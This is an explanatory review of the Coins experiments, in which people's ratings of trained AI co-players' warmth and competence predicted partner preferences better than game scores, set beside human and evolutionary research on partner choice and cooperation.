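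Impressions of warmth and competence were not independent. People rated selfish agents as about 0.3 points more competent than prosocial ones in Studies 1 and 2. Random moves also affected warmth, and the small average increase in the table combines two opposite effects. The published test statistics imply that random moves made one kind of agent seem about 0.6 points warmer in Study 1 and 0.8 in Study 2, while the other kind seemed 0.2 and 0.4 points colder. Presumably the selfish agents seemed warmer because random moves kept them from taking as many coins, and the prosocial agents seemed colder because they sometimes took the wrong ones.

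### Score against impressions

In Studies 1 and 2, people preferred both prosocial agents to both selfish ones. Between the two selfish agents, they preferred the clumsy one.

A person interested only in money might well have the same preferences, since a co-player that leaves your coins alone usually helps your score. To test whether impressions helped explain preferences beyond the effect of score, McKee and colleagues fitted three statistical models to the preferences in each study. One used only the participant's score, another used only perceived warmth and competence, and the third used only the identity of the agents. The third model could capture that people tend to prefer one agent to another, but it did not account for how a particular game had gone.

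The table compares the models on two measures. R² is roughly the share of the variation in preferences that a model accounts for. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for each extra quantity it estimates. A lower AIC is better, but AIC is only useful for comparing models of the same data.

| Model uses | R², Study 1 | R², Study 2 | R², Study 3 | AIC, Study 1 | AIC, Study 2 | AIC, Study 3 |
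|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant score | 0.363 | 0.214 | 0.101 | 1,697.2 | 2,049.4 | 390.5 |
| Agent identity | 0.362 | 0.403 | 0.188 | 1,661.9 | 1,608.7 | 372.5 |
| Warmth and competence | 0.436 | 0.496 | 0.242 | 1,611.2 | 1,510.4 | 356.2 |

The impression model fit better than the score model in every comparison. Its AIC was lower by 86 in Study 1, 539 in Study 2 and 34 in Study 3, and statisticians usually treat a difference of more than about 10 as strong evidence for the better model. The impression model estimates one more quantity than the score model, which adds only 2 points to its AIC.

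The size of the advantage varied a great deal, though. Under the original payoffs, score did nearly as well as impressions. Under the shifted payoffs, impressions accounted for more than twice as much of the variation. Study 2 differed from Study 1 only in its payoffs and the matching change in pay, so how much score matters seems to depend on the rules of the game. (The R² values for Study 3 come from a different formula, because its outcome was a yes or no, so they are not directly comparable with the others.)

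Impressions also predicted preferences better than the agents' identities did, so the impression ratings must reflect both which agent a person had met and how that particular game went or how the person saw it. Some of that extra information might be general mood, since people gave their ratings shortly before stating their preference.

### Warmth, score and competence together

McKee and colleagues put warmth, competence and score into a single model for each study to test whether warmth matters after accounting for score. Separate models cannot test this because warmth and score tend to rise together.

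The results of these models are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 50 per cent chance has odds of 1 and a 75 per cent chance has odds of 3. An odds ratio is the number by which the odds are multiplied when a predictor rises by a given amount. The chance rises with the predictor if the ratio is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. In Study 3, the event was choosing another game with the agent. In Studies 1 and 2, the researchers converted the five possible answers to a scale from 0 to 1 and treated the result like a probability.

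Points and ratings have different units, so the researchers measured each predictor in standard deviations. A standard deviation is a typical amount by which the participants' answers or scores varied on that predictor. The brackets give 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Increase of one standard deviation in | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived warmth | 3.02 (2.54–3.60) | 5.56 (4.74–6.74) | 2.27 (1.65–3.16) |
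| Participant score | 2.13 (1.82–2.50) | 1.50 (1.31–1.71) | 1.47 (1.09–1.98) |
| Perceived competence | 0.85 (0.75–0.96) | 0.80 (0.70–0.91) | no significant effect |

For a participant in Study 1 who was undecided between two agents, the preference for one agent would rise from 50 to 75 per cent of the way along the scale if that agent seemed warmer by one standard deviation. The same increase in score would raise it to 68 per cent, and the same increase in competence would lower it to 46 per cent. In Study 2, the corresponding figures for warmth, score and competence are 85, 60 and 44 per cent.

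Score remained a significant predictor in all three studies, so people did take account of what they earned, or of something closely related to it. In Study 3, the best estimate is clearly higher for warmth than for score, but the confidence intervals overlap, and that study alone leaves some doubt about how much more warmth matters.

### The surprise about competence

In Studies 1 and 2, people were less likely to prefer agents they saw as more competent, the opposite of what McKee and colleagues had expected. In the models that used only impressions, each extra point of perceived competence multiplied the odds of preferring an agent by 0.78 in Study 1 and 0.81 in Study 2. In Study 1, the effect was weaker but still present after the researchers took score into account.

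In Study 3, perceived competence made no significant difference, whether or not the statistical model included score. The 2022 conference version reported that competence remained significant when the model included score, but the 2024 journal version corrects this.

McKee and colleagues call the finding unexpected, yet their summary lists all three of their predictions as supported. That overstates the support for the first, which said people would prefer agents they perceived as warm and competent. Warmth and competence together did predict preferences, but higher perceived competence predicted weaker preference in two studies and had no clear effect in the third.

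The negative effect of competence was small, weaker than the effect of score and much weaker than that of warmth. It also comes from one game and one set of four agents. These results therefore don't establish that people want incompetent partners. McKee and colleagues suggest that the pattern may depend on the algorithm and settings they used, or on instructions that led people to see selfishness as competence.

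### Playing again or playing alone

The choice in Study 3 involved a small amount of real money. The average bonus was $1.25 for two games, or about 62 cents per game, so a poor choice could cost a participant part of that.

It was not obvious whether participants would earn more points alone or with an agent. A participant playing alone had no competition for coins but had to collect every one. Participants playing with a prosocial agent also earned 2 points for each coin of the agent's colour that the agent collected. They earned the same with a selfish agent, but it also took coins of the participant's colour.

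People who had played with a prosocial agent were more likely to play again than people who had played with a selfish one. Among those who had played with a selfish agent, people were more willing to play again if it was the clumsy version. This ranking matches the one in the first two studies, but it comes from comparing separate groups of around 75 people each. The journal article says that participants "favored" some agents over others in this study, but participants did not choose between agents.

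Participants who had scored more were more willing to choose the same agent again. In the model based on score alone, someone who had earned 20 points had roughly a one-in-three chance of doing so, and someone who had earned 40 had about a three-in-five chance. At 31 points, which was about average judging by the bonuses, the chance was close to one in two.

Warmth had a stronger effect. In the model based on impressions alone, each extra point on the warmth scale slightly more than doubled the odds of playing again. Participants rated prosocial agents 1.35 points warmer than selfish ones on average, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. That would raise a 50 per cent chance of playing again to 73 per cent.

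This is the best evidence in the three studies that people's stated preferences were sincere. People acted on their impressions when they had a little money at stake and could leave. Even so, the R² was 0.242, so most of the variation in their choices remains unexplained.

### What participants wrote

At the end of each study, participants described the co-players they remembered. They could describe about 80 per cent of the agents in Studies 1 and 2, and 94 per cent in Study 3, where each participant had only one to remember.

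The selfish agents made some people angry. One participant wrote: "Very aggressive play-style. Almost felt like he was taunting me." The agents could only move around and pick up coins. Another participant wanted to download the program's code and erase the character from the game. The prosocial agents often made people feel guilty, and one participant remembered the red player as "too nice during the game".

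McKee and colleagues picked these comments as illustrations, but they also used a program to score how positive or negative all the descriptions were. In every study, people wrote more positively about agents they had rated as warmer. Competence had no significant effect on tone in Study 1 and a slight positive effect in the other two. In Study 2, people were less likely to prefer competent agents, even though they described them a little more favourably.

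### Attempts to repeat or extend the findings

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the Coins experiments, with either the same agents or newly trained ones. Studies 2 and 3 repeat parts of Study 1 with new participants, which makes it less likely that the results reflect an unusual group of people. But all three studies come from the same team and use the same four agents, so they cannot rule out that something peculiar to those agents affected how people saw them. Testing that would require training more agents.

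In the closest extension of the Coins studies, *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm*, Miyauchi, Groß and Chen (2026) adapted the rating questions to groups of robots. They showed 90 people videos of ten simulated robots searching for a hidden target area. The 125 versions of the group differed in the robots' speed, how far apart the robots stayed, and how long a robot that knew the location kept telling its neighbours before heading there itself. People saw groups that shared the location for longer as warmer and groups that spread out more as more competent, but speed affected neither impression.

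As in Coins, people's impressions of a group's warmth and competence predicted whether they wanted it as a teammate much better than its performance did. With all the predictors measured in standard deviations, the coefficients were 0.74 for warmth, 0.92 for competence and 0.12 for how quickly the group finished. Unlike in Coins, people preferred groups that seemed more competent, and competence predicted their preferences more strongly than warmth did. All the robots had the same goal, so a more able group could not use its ability against anyone.

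The people who stated these preferences had only watched the robots, and their pay did not depend on how the robots performed. Miyauchi and colleagues also ran a second study, in which 16 people each steered one robot and earned a bonus when the group succeeded. They asked these participants how much the task had felt like a joint effort, but not which group they preferred, so the second study cannot show whether people who take part have the same preferences.

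Research on the card game Hanabi, where players also share a goal, suggests something similar, though it did not measure warmth. Siu and colleagues found that the variety of an AI teammate's actions and its ability to play with other AI systems predicted people's preferences better than the final score did.

Samson and Zaleśkiewicz (2026), in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, used a trust game, in which the players' interests partly conflict. One player decides how much money to give another, who may or may not give some back. The researchers varied how warm and competent the second player seemed, and whether it was a person or an AI. The 400 US participants trusted the AI players less than the human ones, especially when the players seemed cold. Unlike the Coins studies, this experiment measured how much people would entrust to a given partner, not whether they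 would choose that partner again.

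## Why did perceived warmth predict people's choices better than their scores?

Four explanations could account for the advantage of warmth over score that McKee and colleagues found, and more than one could be true:

- Warmth is a forecast. An agent that leaves a person's coins alone in one game will probably do so again, while the score from a one-minute game depends heavily on luck.
- Participants could not see their score, so they judged agents by what they could see.
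- Participants had a general liking or dislike for an agent, and it shaped both their ratings and the preferences they gave moments later.
- People value good treatment for its own sake, even when it earns them nothing.

McKee and colleagues did not design their studies to separate these explanations, but some details of the studies count for or against each one.

### A minute of Coins is a small sample

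Suppose a participant and an agent pick up 14 coins between them, which is about average, and each takes half. Under the shifted payoffs of Studies 2 and 3, the participant gets 3 points for each of their own seven pickups. A considerate agent takes only coins of its own colour, each of which gives the participant another 2 points, for a total of 35. A selfish agent takes both colours equally, so only half of its pickups give the participant points, and the total is 28.

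The considerate agent is therefore worth 7 points more. But the number of coins that appear in a game typically varies by about four in either direction, and four fewer coins would lower the participant's score with the considerate agent by 10 points. So a participant could easily score higher in a lucky game with a selfish agent than in an unlucky game with a considerate one.

The original payoffs in Study 1 were much less sensitive to luck. The same participant would earn 7 points with the considerate agent and 0 with the selfish one, so the gap is again 7. With four fewer coins, the participant would lose only 2 points with the considerate agent and none with the selfish one. A participant's score was therefore a much better sign of how the agent had behaved in Study 1 than in Study 2, and it also predicted preferences much better. McKee and colleagues do not make this comparison, but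 it follows from their payoffs and fits the forecasting explanation well.

Money is another reason for the difference between the studies. A gap of 7 points was worth 70 cents in Study 1 and only 14 cents in Study 2, so participants in Study 2 had less reason to care about it. Each extra point multiplied the odds of preferring an agent by 1.12 in Study 1 and by 1.06 in Study 2.

An impression of warmth can also reflect behavior that the score doesn't record, such as an agent turning away from a coin, or racing for one and just missing it. In Studies 1 and 2, participants met each agent three times, so later ratings could reflect earlier games, while the score in the statistical model came only from the two games being compared. Study 3 removed this advantage for warmth because everyone had played just one game, and warmth still predicted choices better than score did.

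Forecasting cannot be the whole explanation, though. In Studies 1 and 2, participants had no use for a forecast because their stated preferences did not affect whom they played next. Warmth still strongly predicted those preferences.

Each agent's network stayed the same from one participant to the next, so if one person found an agent warmer than most people did, that usually reflected the person or the luck of the game. It didn't mean the agent would play more kindly in the next round. The agent's identity would have been the best forecast of its play, but participants' impressions predicted their preferences better than identity did. This also counts against the idea that the ratings predicted choices because they were forecasts of how the agent would play. However, participants didn't know which agent they had, so they may have been forecasting as well as they could and sometimes getting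 it wrong.

### A score that participants had to work out themselves

The on-screen list showed the latest three pickups, which covered roughly the last 13 seconds at about 14 pickups a minute. To know their score, participants would have had to add up the payoffs from both players' pickups while steering around the room. In Study 1, they saw the screen confirming their bonus after all twelve games, when they had already stated every preference.

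The statistical models use the score that the computer recorded, which participants could only estimate. A participant might wrongly believe that an agent made them lose a lot of points, rate it as cold, and refuse to play with it again. The model includes their actual score, which was fine, so it would attribute the refusal to low warmth even though the participant was thinking about money.

The models account for the points people earned but not for the points they thought they had earned, which is probably the biggest gap in the claim that warmth matters beyond the score. None of the three studies varied what the screen displayed, so nobody can tell from them how much of the effect of warmth would disappear if participants could see their totals.

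### A general liking for the agent

A good mood or an amusing moment in the game could have raised both a participant's ratings of an agent and their later preference for it. People also like to be consistent, so someone who has just rated a co-player "extremely" warm may feel odd refusing to play with it.

The result for competence is some evidence against this explanation. If liking an agent made people rate it more generously on everything, the agents they preferred should also have seemed more competent. Instead, perceived competence counted slightly against an agent or made no clear difference. This evidence is not decisive, because the statistical models compare agents that seemed equally warm. People may have given higher competence ratings to agents they liked, and the effect may have turned negative only after the model accounted for warmth. McKee and colleagues do not report the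 relationship between competence and preference without that adjustment.

Random assignment provides better evidence, because differences in mood cannot explain why people in Study 3 who were assigned a considerate agent were more willing to play again. The agent's identity alone accounted for about four-fifths as much of the variation in choices as impressions did, and the proportion was similar in the other two studies. Likes and dislikes unrelated to the agent's type therefore probably contributed a minority of the predictive power. The exact share is unknown because McKee and colleagues did not put identity and impressions into the same model.

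If people like an agent because of how it behaved, such as leaving their coins alone, and then choose it because they like it, this explanation becomes hard to distinguish from the idea that people value good treatment.

### What good treatment is worth

Some participants took their treatment personally. The one who wanted to erase a selfish agent from the game objected to its refusal to cooperate as well as to the lost points, complaining that it had been hateful "when we both could have benefited by collecting our own colors".

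In experiments with human partners, people also respond to what the partner could have done instead. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. *Fairness overrides reputation* describes a version in which the proposer could choose between only two divisions. People rejected an offer of $2 out of $10 much more often when the proposer could have offered an equal split than when the only alternative was to keep all $10. The offer was worth the same in both cases, so the responders were reacting to the proposer's intentions.

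Participants' choices in Study 3 affected their bonuses, but whether those choices show that people will pay for good treatment depends on how much participants could have earned alone. McKee and colleagues do not report what participants earned when they played alone, although they presumably recorded it. The calculation below is not theirs, but it uses their payoffs. It assumes that a pair collects N coins and splits them evenly, and that a lone player collects fN coins, where f is a fraction, and gets 3 points for each coin of either colour.

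| Second game | Points | Points if N = 14 | Bonus if N = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a considerate agent | 2.5N | 35 | 70 cents |
| With a selfish agent | 2N | 28 | 56 cents |
| Alone | 3fN | 42f | 84f cents |

Playing alone pays better than playing with a selfish agent if f is above 2/3, and better than playing with a considerate agent if f is above 5/6. With 14 coins as the benchmark, a lone player who collects nine or fewer would earn more with either kind of agent, and one who collects twelve or more would earn more alone. One who collects ten or eleven would earn more by keeping a considerate agent and leaving a selfish one. Participants tended to do this, and in that narrow range money alone would explain the pattern.

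Twelve looks like an easy target. About eighteen coins appear in a game, one every 16 or 17 steps, and two randomly chosen cells in the room are only about seven steps apart on average. A lone player who walked fairly directly to each new coin could keep up, even with some wasted steps. Pairs left about four coins uncollected, which may mean that people were slower than this, or that they left coins for their considerate partners. (The even split is also generous to skilled selfish agents. If a selfish agent took 60 per cent of the coins, the participant would get only 1.8N.)

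Participants probably earned the most by playing alone. Someone who would have collected 15 coins alone gave up about 20 cents by staying with a considerate agent, so something other than money must have made staying worthwhile. It could have been the pleasure of being treated well, but 20 cents is also little enough that participants might have given it up just to make the minute less boring.

Some participants may have misjudged what they could earn, since their only experience of playing alone was the short practice round. Some also stayed with selfish agents, which would have cost them about 34 cents on the same assumptions. That choice is hard to explain by a preference for being treated well, and it suggests that not everyone had worked out the payoffs, or that some enjoyed the competition.

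The refusals are even weaker evidence of whether people value good treatment for its own sake. Someone who left a selfish agent may have resented it, but probably also earned more by leaving. The scores of the participants who played alone would show whether staying with a considerate agent cost money, and releasing those scores would require no new experiment.

### Why skill counted against an agent

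The payoffs also help explain why people were less inclined to choose agents that seemed competent. Under the original rules, no agent could use its skill to raise the participant's score, and a more skilled selfish agent lowered that score more.

The shifted rules in Study 2 changed this for considerate agents. Every coin they collected gave the participant 2 points, so a faster considerate agent could be a better partner, at least when it reached coins the participant would have missed. A faster selfish agent still got to more of the participant's coins first. A participant who wanted points should therefore have preferred a more skilled agent if it was considerate and a less skilled one if it was selfish.

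The published models cannot test this because they estimate a single effect of competence for all four agents. But McKee and colleagues describe a preference for the clumsy selfish agent over the skilled selfish one, and no similar preference between the two considerate agents. The negative effect of competence may therefore come mostly from the selfish pair.

McKee and colleagues suggest that participants may have seen selfishness itself as a kind of skill. If so, the competence ratings contained some information about selfishness that the warmth ratings had missed, and we would expect competence to have a negative effect. "Competent" can mean good at winning, especially if the tutorial accidentally made the game seem competitive.

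McKee and colleagues also note that they tested only a few settings. Testing more might reveal agents whose skill people welcomed, or what psychologists call compensation, in which people see an incompetent partner as exceptionally warm. The overlap between skill and harm seems the simpler explanation, since it follows from the rules of the game and doesn't require participants to have misunderstood anything.

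### What people want in a human partner

Studies of how people choose human partners can rule out some explanations that the Coins studies leave open. In *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, Raihani and Barclay (2016) showed people exactly what each potential partner had done with their money, so no score was hidden.

Some of their participants received either $2.50 or $0.50 and gave another person 50 or 20 per cent of it. Others then saw two of these givers and chose one to receive money from in a second round. In the most revealing comparison, a rich but stingy giver had handed over 50 cents and a poor but fair one had handed over 25 cents. Participants also knew the chance that the two givers would swap budgets before the second round.

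| Chance of a swap | Expected from rich, stingy giver | Expected from poor, fair giver | Chose rich, stingy giver | Chose poor, fair giver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46 cents | 35 cents | 37% | 50% |
| 50% | 30 cents | 75 cents | 12% | 74% |

The remaining participants had no preference. Adults clearly preferred poor, fair partners to rich, unfair ones only in the second row, where the fair giver was also the better investment. In the first row, 57 per cent of those with a preference chose the fair giver, which is not significantly different from an even split. Even so, later papers often cite this study as showing that adults prefer poor, fair partners.

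Even so, about half of the participants in the first row gave up roughly a quarter of their expected payment to have the fair partner. They could see the amounts, and they did not rate anyone's warmth before choosing. This is better evidence than Study 3 provides that many people value fairness for its own sake. Confusion probably does not explain their choice, because choices in the other comparisons followed the expected payments. When both givers were fair and a swap was unlikely, 90 per cent of those with a preference chose the rich one.

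Raihani and Barclay suggest that some participants wanted to punish the stingy giver. Participants did not know that givers would play a second round even if nobody chose them, so they may have thought rejecting a giver would exclude that giver from the round. People who refuse a selfish agent in Coins could have a similar motive. The priority on fairness may develop with age, since *Children avoid inefficient but fair partners in a cooperative game* reports that children avoided fair partners when fairness was wasteful.

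People's priorities also depend on what they need a partner for. In *Task affordances affect partner preferences*, Matej Hrkalovic, Li and colleagues (2025) compared two tasks across four studies. They recruited 1,021 people and analysed the answers of the 897 who passed their checks. In the trust task, each partner had £5 and could give any part of it to the other, who received the gift plus 20 per cent. Both ended up with £6 if they gave everything and £5 if they gave nothing, but each did best by keeping their own money and receiving the other's. In the competence task, the partners shared a pot of money and each tried to solve a puzzle. They split the whole pot if both succeeded and half of it if only one did, so neither could gain at the other's expense.

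When participants had to name the most important trait in a partner, 50 per cent of those facing the trust task chose trustworthiness and 16 per cent chose competence. For the competence task, 8 per cent chose trustworthiness and 60 per cent chose competence.

Matej Hrkalovic and colleagues found mixed evidence for their conclusion that people strongly prefer warmth overall. In their third study, where participants read descriptions of possible partners, trustworthiness predicted choices more strongly than competence across the two tasks combined. In their first study, however, participants divided a budget among ten traits and gave 29 per cent to competence and 18 per cent to trustworthiness. Even for the trust task, they gave the two traits similar amounts.

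They also describe a study by Eisenbruch and Roney (2017), in which the partners' interests conflicted but a partner's productivity affected how much both could earn. Participants wanted to keep partners who were generous and productive, but cared more about generosity. That game combined the two demands that Matej Hrkalovic and colleagues separated. It resembles Coins under the shifted payoffs, where an agent's skill can help or harm the participant.

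Eisenbruch and Krasnow (2022) propose that people emphasize warmth because potential partners in the human past differed more in their willingness to help than in their ability. The four Coins agents also seemed to differ much more in warmth than in competence.

People made all of these choices from written information. But in *Partner perceptions during brief online interactions shape partner selection and cooperation*, Matej Hrkalovic, Dudzik and colleagues (2025) put 279 participants into groups of four to six, and each person had a three-minute video conversation with every other member. Participants then rated each other and said whom they wanted as a partner for one of the same two tasks. The table compares the odds ratios from this study with those from the written descriptions.

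| Participants' information | Trust task: warmth | Trust task: competence | Competence task: warmth | Competence task: competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written descriptions | 3.19 | 1.23 (not significant) | 1.04 (not significant) | 3.39 |
| Video conversations | 2.37 | 0.76 (not significant) | 1.97 | 2.80 |

(For the written descriptions, "warmth" is perceived trustworthiness only. For the conversations it also includes friendliness.)

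People who read descriptions ignored warmth when it could not affect their earnings, but people who had talked to each other preferred warm partners even for the puzzle task. They would solve the puzzle without further contact, so a pleasant partner could not make it more enjoyable. A separate analysis suggests that friendliness mattered more to them than trustworthiness. Their preference looks like general liking, which probably played some part in Coins too, where participants had also just spent time with the partner they were judging.

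In the trust task after the conversations, competence was slightly negatively related to choice, just short of statistical significance. The result in Coins was similar, but the partners here were people, so the peculiarities of four trained agents cannot explain this one. One near-significant result is weak evidence, but it suggests that people may be wary of a partner's ability when the partner could use it against them.

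The conversation study also shows that perceived warmth can predict behavior poorly. People who seemed warmer did not give significantly more money in the trust task, and people whom others had chosen gave only slightly more than those who had not been chosen. In Raihani and Barclay's study, by contrast, 268 of 298 givers shared the same proportion in both rounds. Watching someone do a task appears to predict what they will do next in it much better than talking to them for three minutes. Impressions in Coins came from watching the agents play, so they were more likely to be accurate.

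In both settings, participants treated the partners they had chosen better than those they had not. After the conversations, participants in the trust task gave an average of 7.0 of their 10 units to people they had chosen and 4.5 to people they had not. In the last of the four studies with descriptions, participants also earned more with the partners they had chosen, slightly more in the trust task and much more in the competence task.

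In *User Reliance on AI Support for Collaborative Partner Selection*, Matej Hrkalovic, Dudzik and colleagues (2026) assume that people put too much weight on trustworthiness when a task calls for ability, and ask whether they would accept help from an AI system. The 397 participants divided 100 points among four traits to describe their ideal partner for each of the two tasks. They then received a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or only relevant information, and could revise their answers. People followed the advice more when the system seemed intelligent, and its apparent social ability mattered less.

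The premise is only partly right. In the written studies, people shifted towards competence without help when the task required it. The conversations support the premise more, since people kept favouring warm partners for a task where warmth was useless.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A new version of Study 3 could test all four explanations with a few changes to the game. The most important change would be to make good treatment no longer go together with high earnings. In the calculation above, a participant earns as much with a selfish agent as with a considerate one if the selfish agent's room produces 25 per cent more coins. With 50 per cent more coins, the participant would earn 3N points with the selfish agent and 2.5N with the considerate one. Participants would need to know that the room would produce coins at the same rate in the second game.

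| Change | What the result would indicate |
|---|---|
| Put selfish agents in richer rooms, so that participants earn more with them | If people still prefer considerate agents, they are not just forecasting their earnings |
| Show half the participants a running total | If score becomes a much stronger predictor and warmth a weaker one, the hidden score explains part of the original result |
| Let some participants choose without rating the agent, and have other people rate recordings of their games | If the observers' ratings predict the players' choices, the players' moods and their wish to be consistent cannot be responsible |
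| Pay some participants a fixed amount for a second game with the agent, however it goes | If warmth still predicts their choices, people want good treatment or pleasant company even when it cannot affect their pay |

The experiment should also offer a known payment for playing alone and vary it between participants. The payment at which people stop choosing a considerate agent would show how much playing with it is worth to them. If they stopped choosing an equally profitable selfish agent at a lower payment, the difference would show how much they value good treatment. *Social environment-based opportunity costs dictate when people leave social interactions* used a related design with partners who began by sharing about half of their money and became less generous at different rates. The researchers varied how many fair partners were available elsewhere and measured how long people stayed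 before leaving.

Some participants should be offered a game with an agent they have not met as the alternative. A refusal would then reflect their judgement of the agent they turned down rather than a wish to play alone.

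## How does freedom to choose partners sustain cooperation?

When a participant in Coins refused an agent, the agent lost nothing and played the same way with the next person. Among people and in many other species, individuals usually lose something when others refuse them as partners. The risk of that loss can give even someone who cares only about their own gains a reason to treat partners well.

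Partner choice sustains cooperation under four conditions. Potential partners have to differ in generosity, or choosing between them makes no difference. Choosers need some information about those differences, from experience or from watching others. They must be able to leave a partner or turn one down. Finally, they need a better option, since otherwise a bad partner is still the best one available. If all four conditions hold, generous individuals end up mostly with each other, while selfish ones spend more time alone or with other selfish individuals. Generosity can then spread because individuals learn that it benefits them, or because generous individuals leave more offspring.

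### What a selfish player gains and loses

Suppose Red always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, and each new partner cooperates at first but leaves after one bad round. Red gets 3 points, spends *s* rounds looking for someone else, and then does the same again. If a player earns *u* points per round while alone, Red's average per round is

(3 + s·u) / (1 + s).

A player who cooperates and keeps a cooperative partner earns 2 points per round. The table shows what Red earns.

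| Rounds spent searching | Being alone pays 0 | Being alone pays 1 | Being alone pays 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 1.40 | 1.80 |

If Red can replace a partner immediately, the partner's freedom to leave doesn't deter Red from cheating. The review *Game theory in biology* notes that switching can even help cheats, who can quickly exploit one partner after another. If Red gets nothing while alone, one round of searching is enough to make cheating worse than cooperating. If Red gets 1.5 while alone, the search has to last more than two rounds, and if Red gets 2 or more, no search is long enough.

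Reputation has the same effect as a longer search. If potential partners can find out what Red did, fewer of them will cooperate with Red at the start, so Red will wait longer for the next 3 points.

The time and points lost in searching also affect the victim's decision. Suppose Blue has five rounds left with Red, and finding a new partner takes one round, in which Blue scores 0. Staying would also earn Blue 0 points, since both will defect. A cooperative replacement would bring Blue 8 points over the remaining four rounds, while another defector would lose Blue 1 point before Blue stopped cooperating. Blue should therefore leave if more than one in nine of the available partners are cooperative. If searching also takes 3 points from Blue, more than four in nine must be cooperative. So cooperation does best when searching loses a player enough to hurt someone whose partners keep leaving,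 but not so much that victims stay with defectors.

### Leaving instead of retaliating

Biologists distinguish partner choice from partner control, which means changing a partner's behaviour through reward or punishment. The best-known form of control is tit for tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection* points out that early models of reciprocity favoured strategies like this because they paired individuals at random and did not let them switch partners.

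Leaving a selfish partner can help even if that partner never changes, because the player can look for a different one, whereas retaliation helps only if the partner responds to it. In Coins, for example, grabbing a selfish agent's coins in return would not have made it behave better.

In the evolutionary model of *Repeated games with partner choice*, average cooperation rose when individuals could leave their partners, even though the option to leave also weakens partner control by letting a defector walk away before the partner retaliates. Players who punish defection by leaving can end up together, which gives cooperative strategies an advantage they would not have under random pairing.

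### Competition to be chosen

Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein proposed in 1994 that biologists treat cooperation as a biological market, in which individuals compete to be chosen as partners by offering better terms. No outside authority enforces these exchanges, but an individual that offers too little may lose its partner to a rival. In their 2016 review, *Biological trade and markets*, Hammerstein and Noë argue that the mere possibility of choosing partners stabilises many exchanges in which one side could otherwise cheat.

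Partner choice can make individuals who are in demand less generous, because their better alternatives let them get away with giving less. *Market forces influence helping behaviour in cooperatively breeding paper wasps* tested this in the field. Subordinate female wasps help on a nest where another female is dominant. To check whether these helpers had anywhere else to go, the researchers removed whole nests and released one female from each. At least 24 of 32 recent arrivals and 17 of 34 established subordinates joined other nests or started new ones with other females. When the researchers then gave subordinates more outside options, the subordinates foraged less for their groups.

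In 1998, Gilbert Roberts described how individuals compete to be more generous than one another, which he called competitive altruism. In ordinary reciprocity, it is enough to match what a partner gives, but someone who wants to be chosen has to give more than the other candidates. Suppose being chosen is worth 10 points and an observer will pick the more generous of two candidates. If one gives 3 points, the other has a reason to give 4, and the first then has a reason to give 5. They can keep outbidding each other until the gifts use up much of the prize. Competing is also risky because the losing candidate has usually given something away too.

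McNamara, Barta and colleagues (2008), in *The coevolution of choosiness and cooperation*, showed how cooperativeness and choosiness can each increase the other. In their simulations, each individual inherits a level of cooperativeness and a minimum level it will accept from a partner. Neither level changes in response to how the partner behaves. After each round, either partner can end the relationship, and both then get new partners at random. Yam, in *Choosiness for Cooperation*, explains that individuals whose partners keep leaving lose more from having to search for new ones.

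Mutation keeps producing individuals who are a little more or less cooperative than average. At first, a slightly choosy individual gains by leaving the worst partners. As choosy individuals become more common, uncooperative ones have to search for new partners more often, so cooperativeness rises. Better partners are then easier to find, which favors even choosier individuals. The process needs long lives, because a good partner is worth searching for only if there is time left to benefit. It also needs continuing variation, because if everyone were equally cooperative, choosy individuals would spend effort searching and find nobody better.

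In the simulations of *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, individuals could either accept a random partner or look for one with a good reputation. About 88 per cent of decisions were cooperative, but only half of the population were choosers. This may be because a random partner is nearly as good as a carefully chosen one when almost everyone cooperates, so those who don't choose still benefit from the cooperation that choosers encourage.

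### Help that nobody sees

These models leave out a way that easy replacement can reduce cooperation. A person who depends on a particular partner has a reason to keep that partner safe and well, even when no one would know, but the reason is weaker if another partner would do just as well. In *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*, Barclay (2025) worked out how this effect combines with the benefits of partner choice.

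In this model, a relationship continues after each round with probability *w*. Cooperation costs each partner *c* and gives the other *b*, so a relationship is worth (b − c)/(1 − w) in total. Now suppose one partner is at risk, and the other can pay *a* to raise the chance that the relationship survives by Δw. If it ends anyway, the helper finds an equally good replacement with probability *f*. When nobody will know about the help, it pays if

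(1 − f) · Δw · (b − c)/(1 − w) > a.

Suppose each round of cooperation is worth 2 points and *w* is 0.9, so the relationship is worth 20 points. Help that raises the relationship's chance of surviving by 5 percentage points is worth 1 point if the partner is irreplaceable, but only 0.25 points if the chance of finding a replacement is 75 per cent.

The result changes if the partner and a potential replacement are both watching, and both would stop cooperating with someone who failed to help. Then it is worth giving up as many as 19 points to help an irreplaceable partner, and as many as 19.75 if the chance of replacement is 75 per cent. Most of this value comes from being watched, and partner choice adds a little more because the observer may be the next partner. Partner choice can reduce even visible help if observers often overlook a failure to help. In this example, that happens when they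 treat the failure as a defection less than half of the time.

Barclay warns that partner choice may therefore encourage a superficial kind of cooperation, in which people help in public but replace a partner who is in real trouble. (Whether a trained agent would learn to seem warm without being so is a separate question, which a later section covers.)

### Experiments with people

Barclay and Willer (2007), in *Partner Choice Creates Competitive Altruism in Humans*, tested whether people give more when others can choose them as partners. Two players each donated between $0 and $10, and the researchers doubled the donations. A third player then played another game with one of them. In some sessions, the researchers paired them at random, either with or without telling the third player about the donations. In others, the third player knew the amounts and chose between the two.

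People gave more when a third player could choose between them as partners, and that player chose the more generous of the two more often. This increase went beyond the effect of being watched. There was also some evidence that people became more sceptical of generosity when faking it was especially profitable.

A later experiment, *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*, did not find the same escalation. Participants spent about as much on helping or punishing when observers could choose them as when observers could only watch. The paper suggests that they had little reason to compete because being chosen might bring them nothing. Their new partner could decide to send nothing, whereas in Barclay and Willer's study the next game gave the chosen player new money to share.

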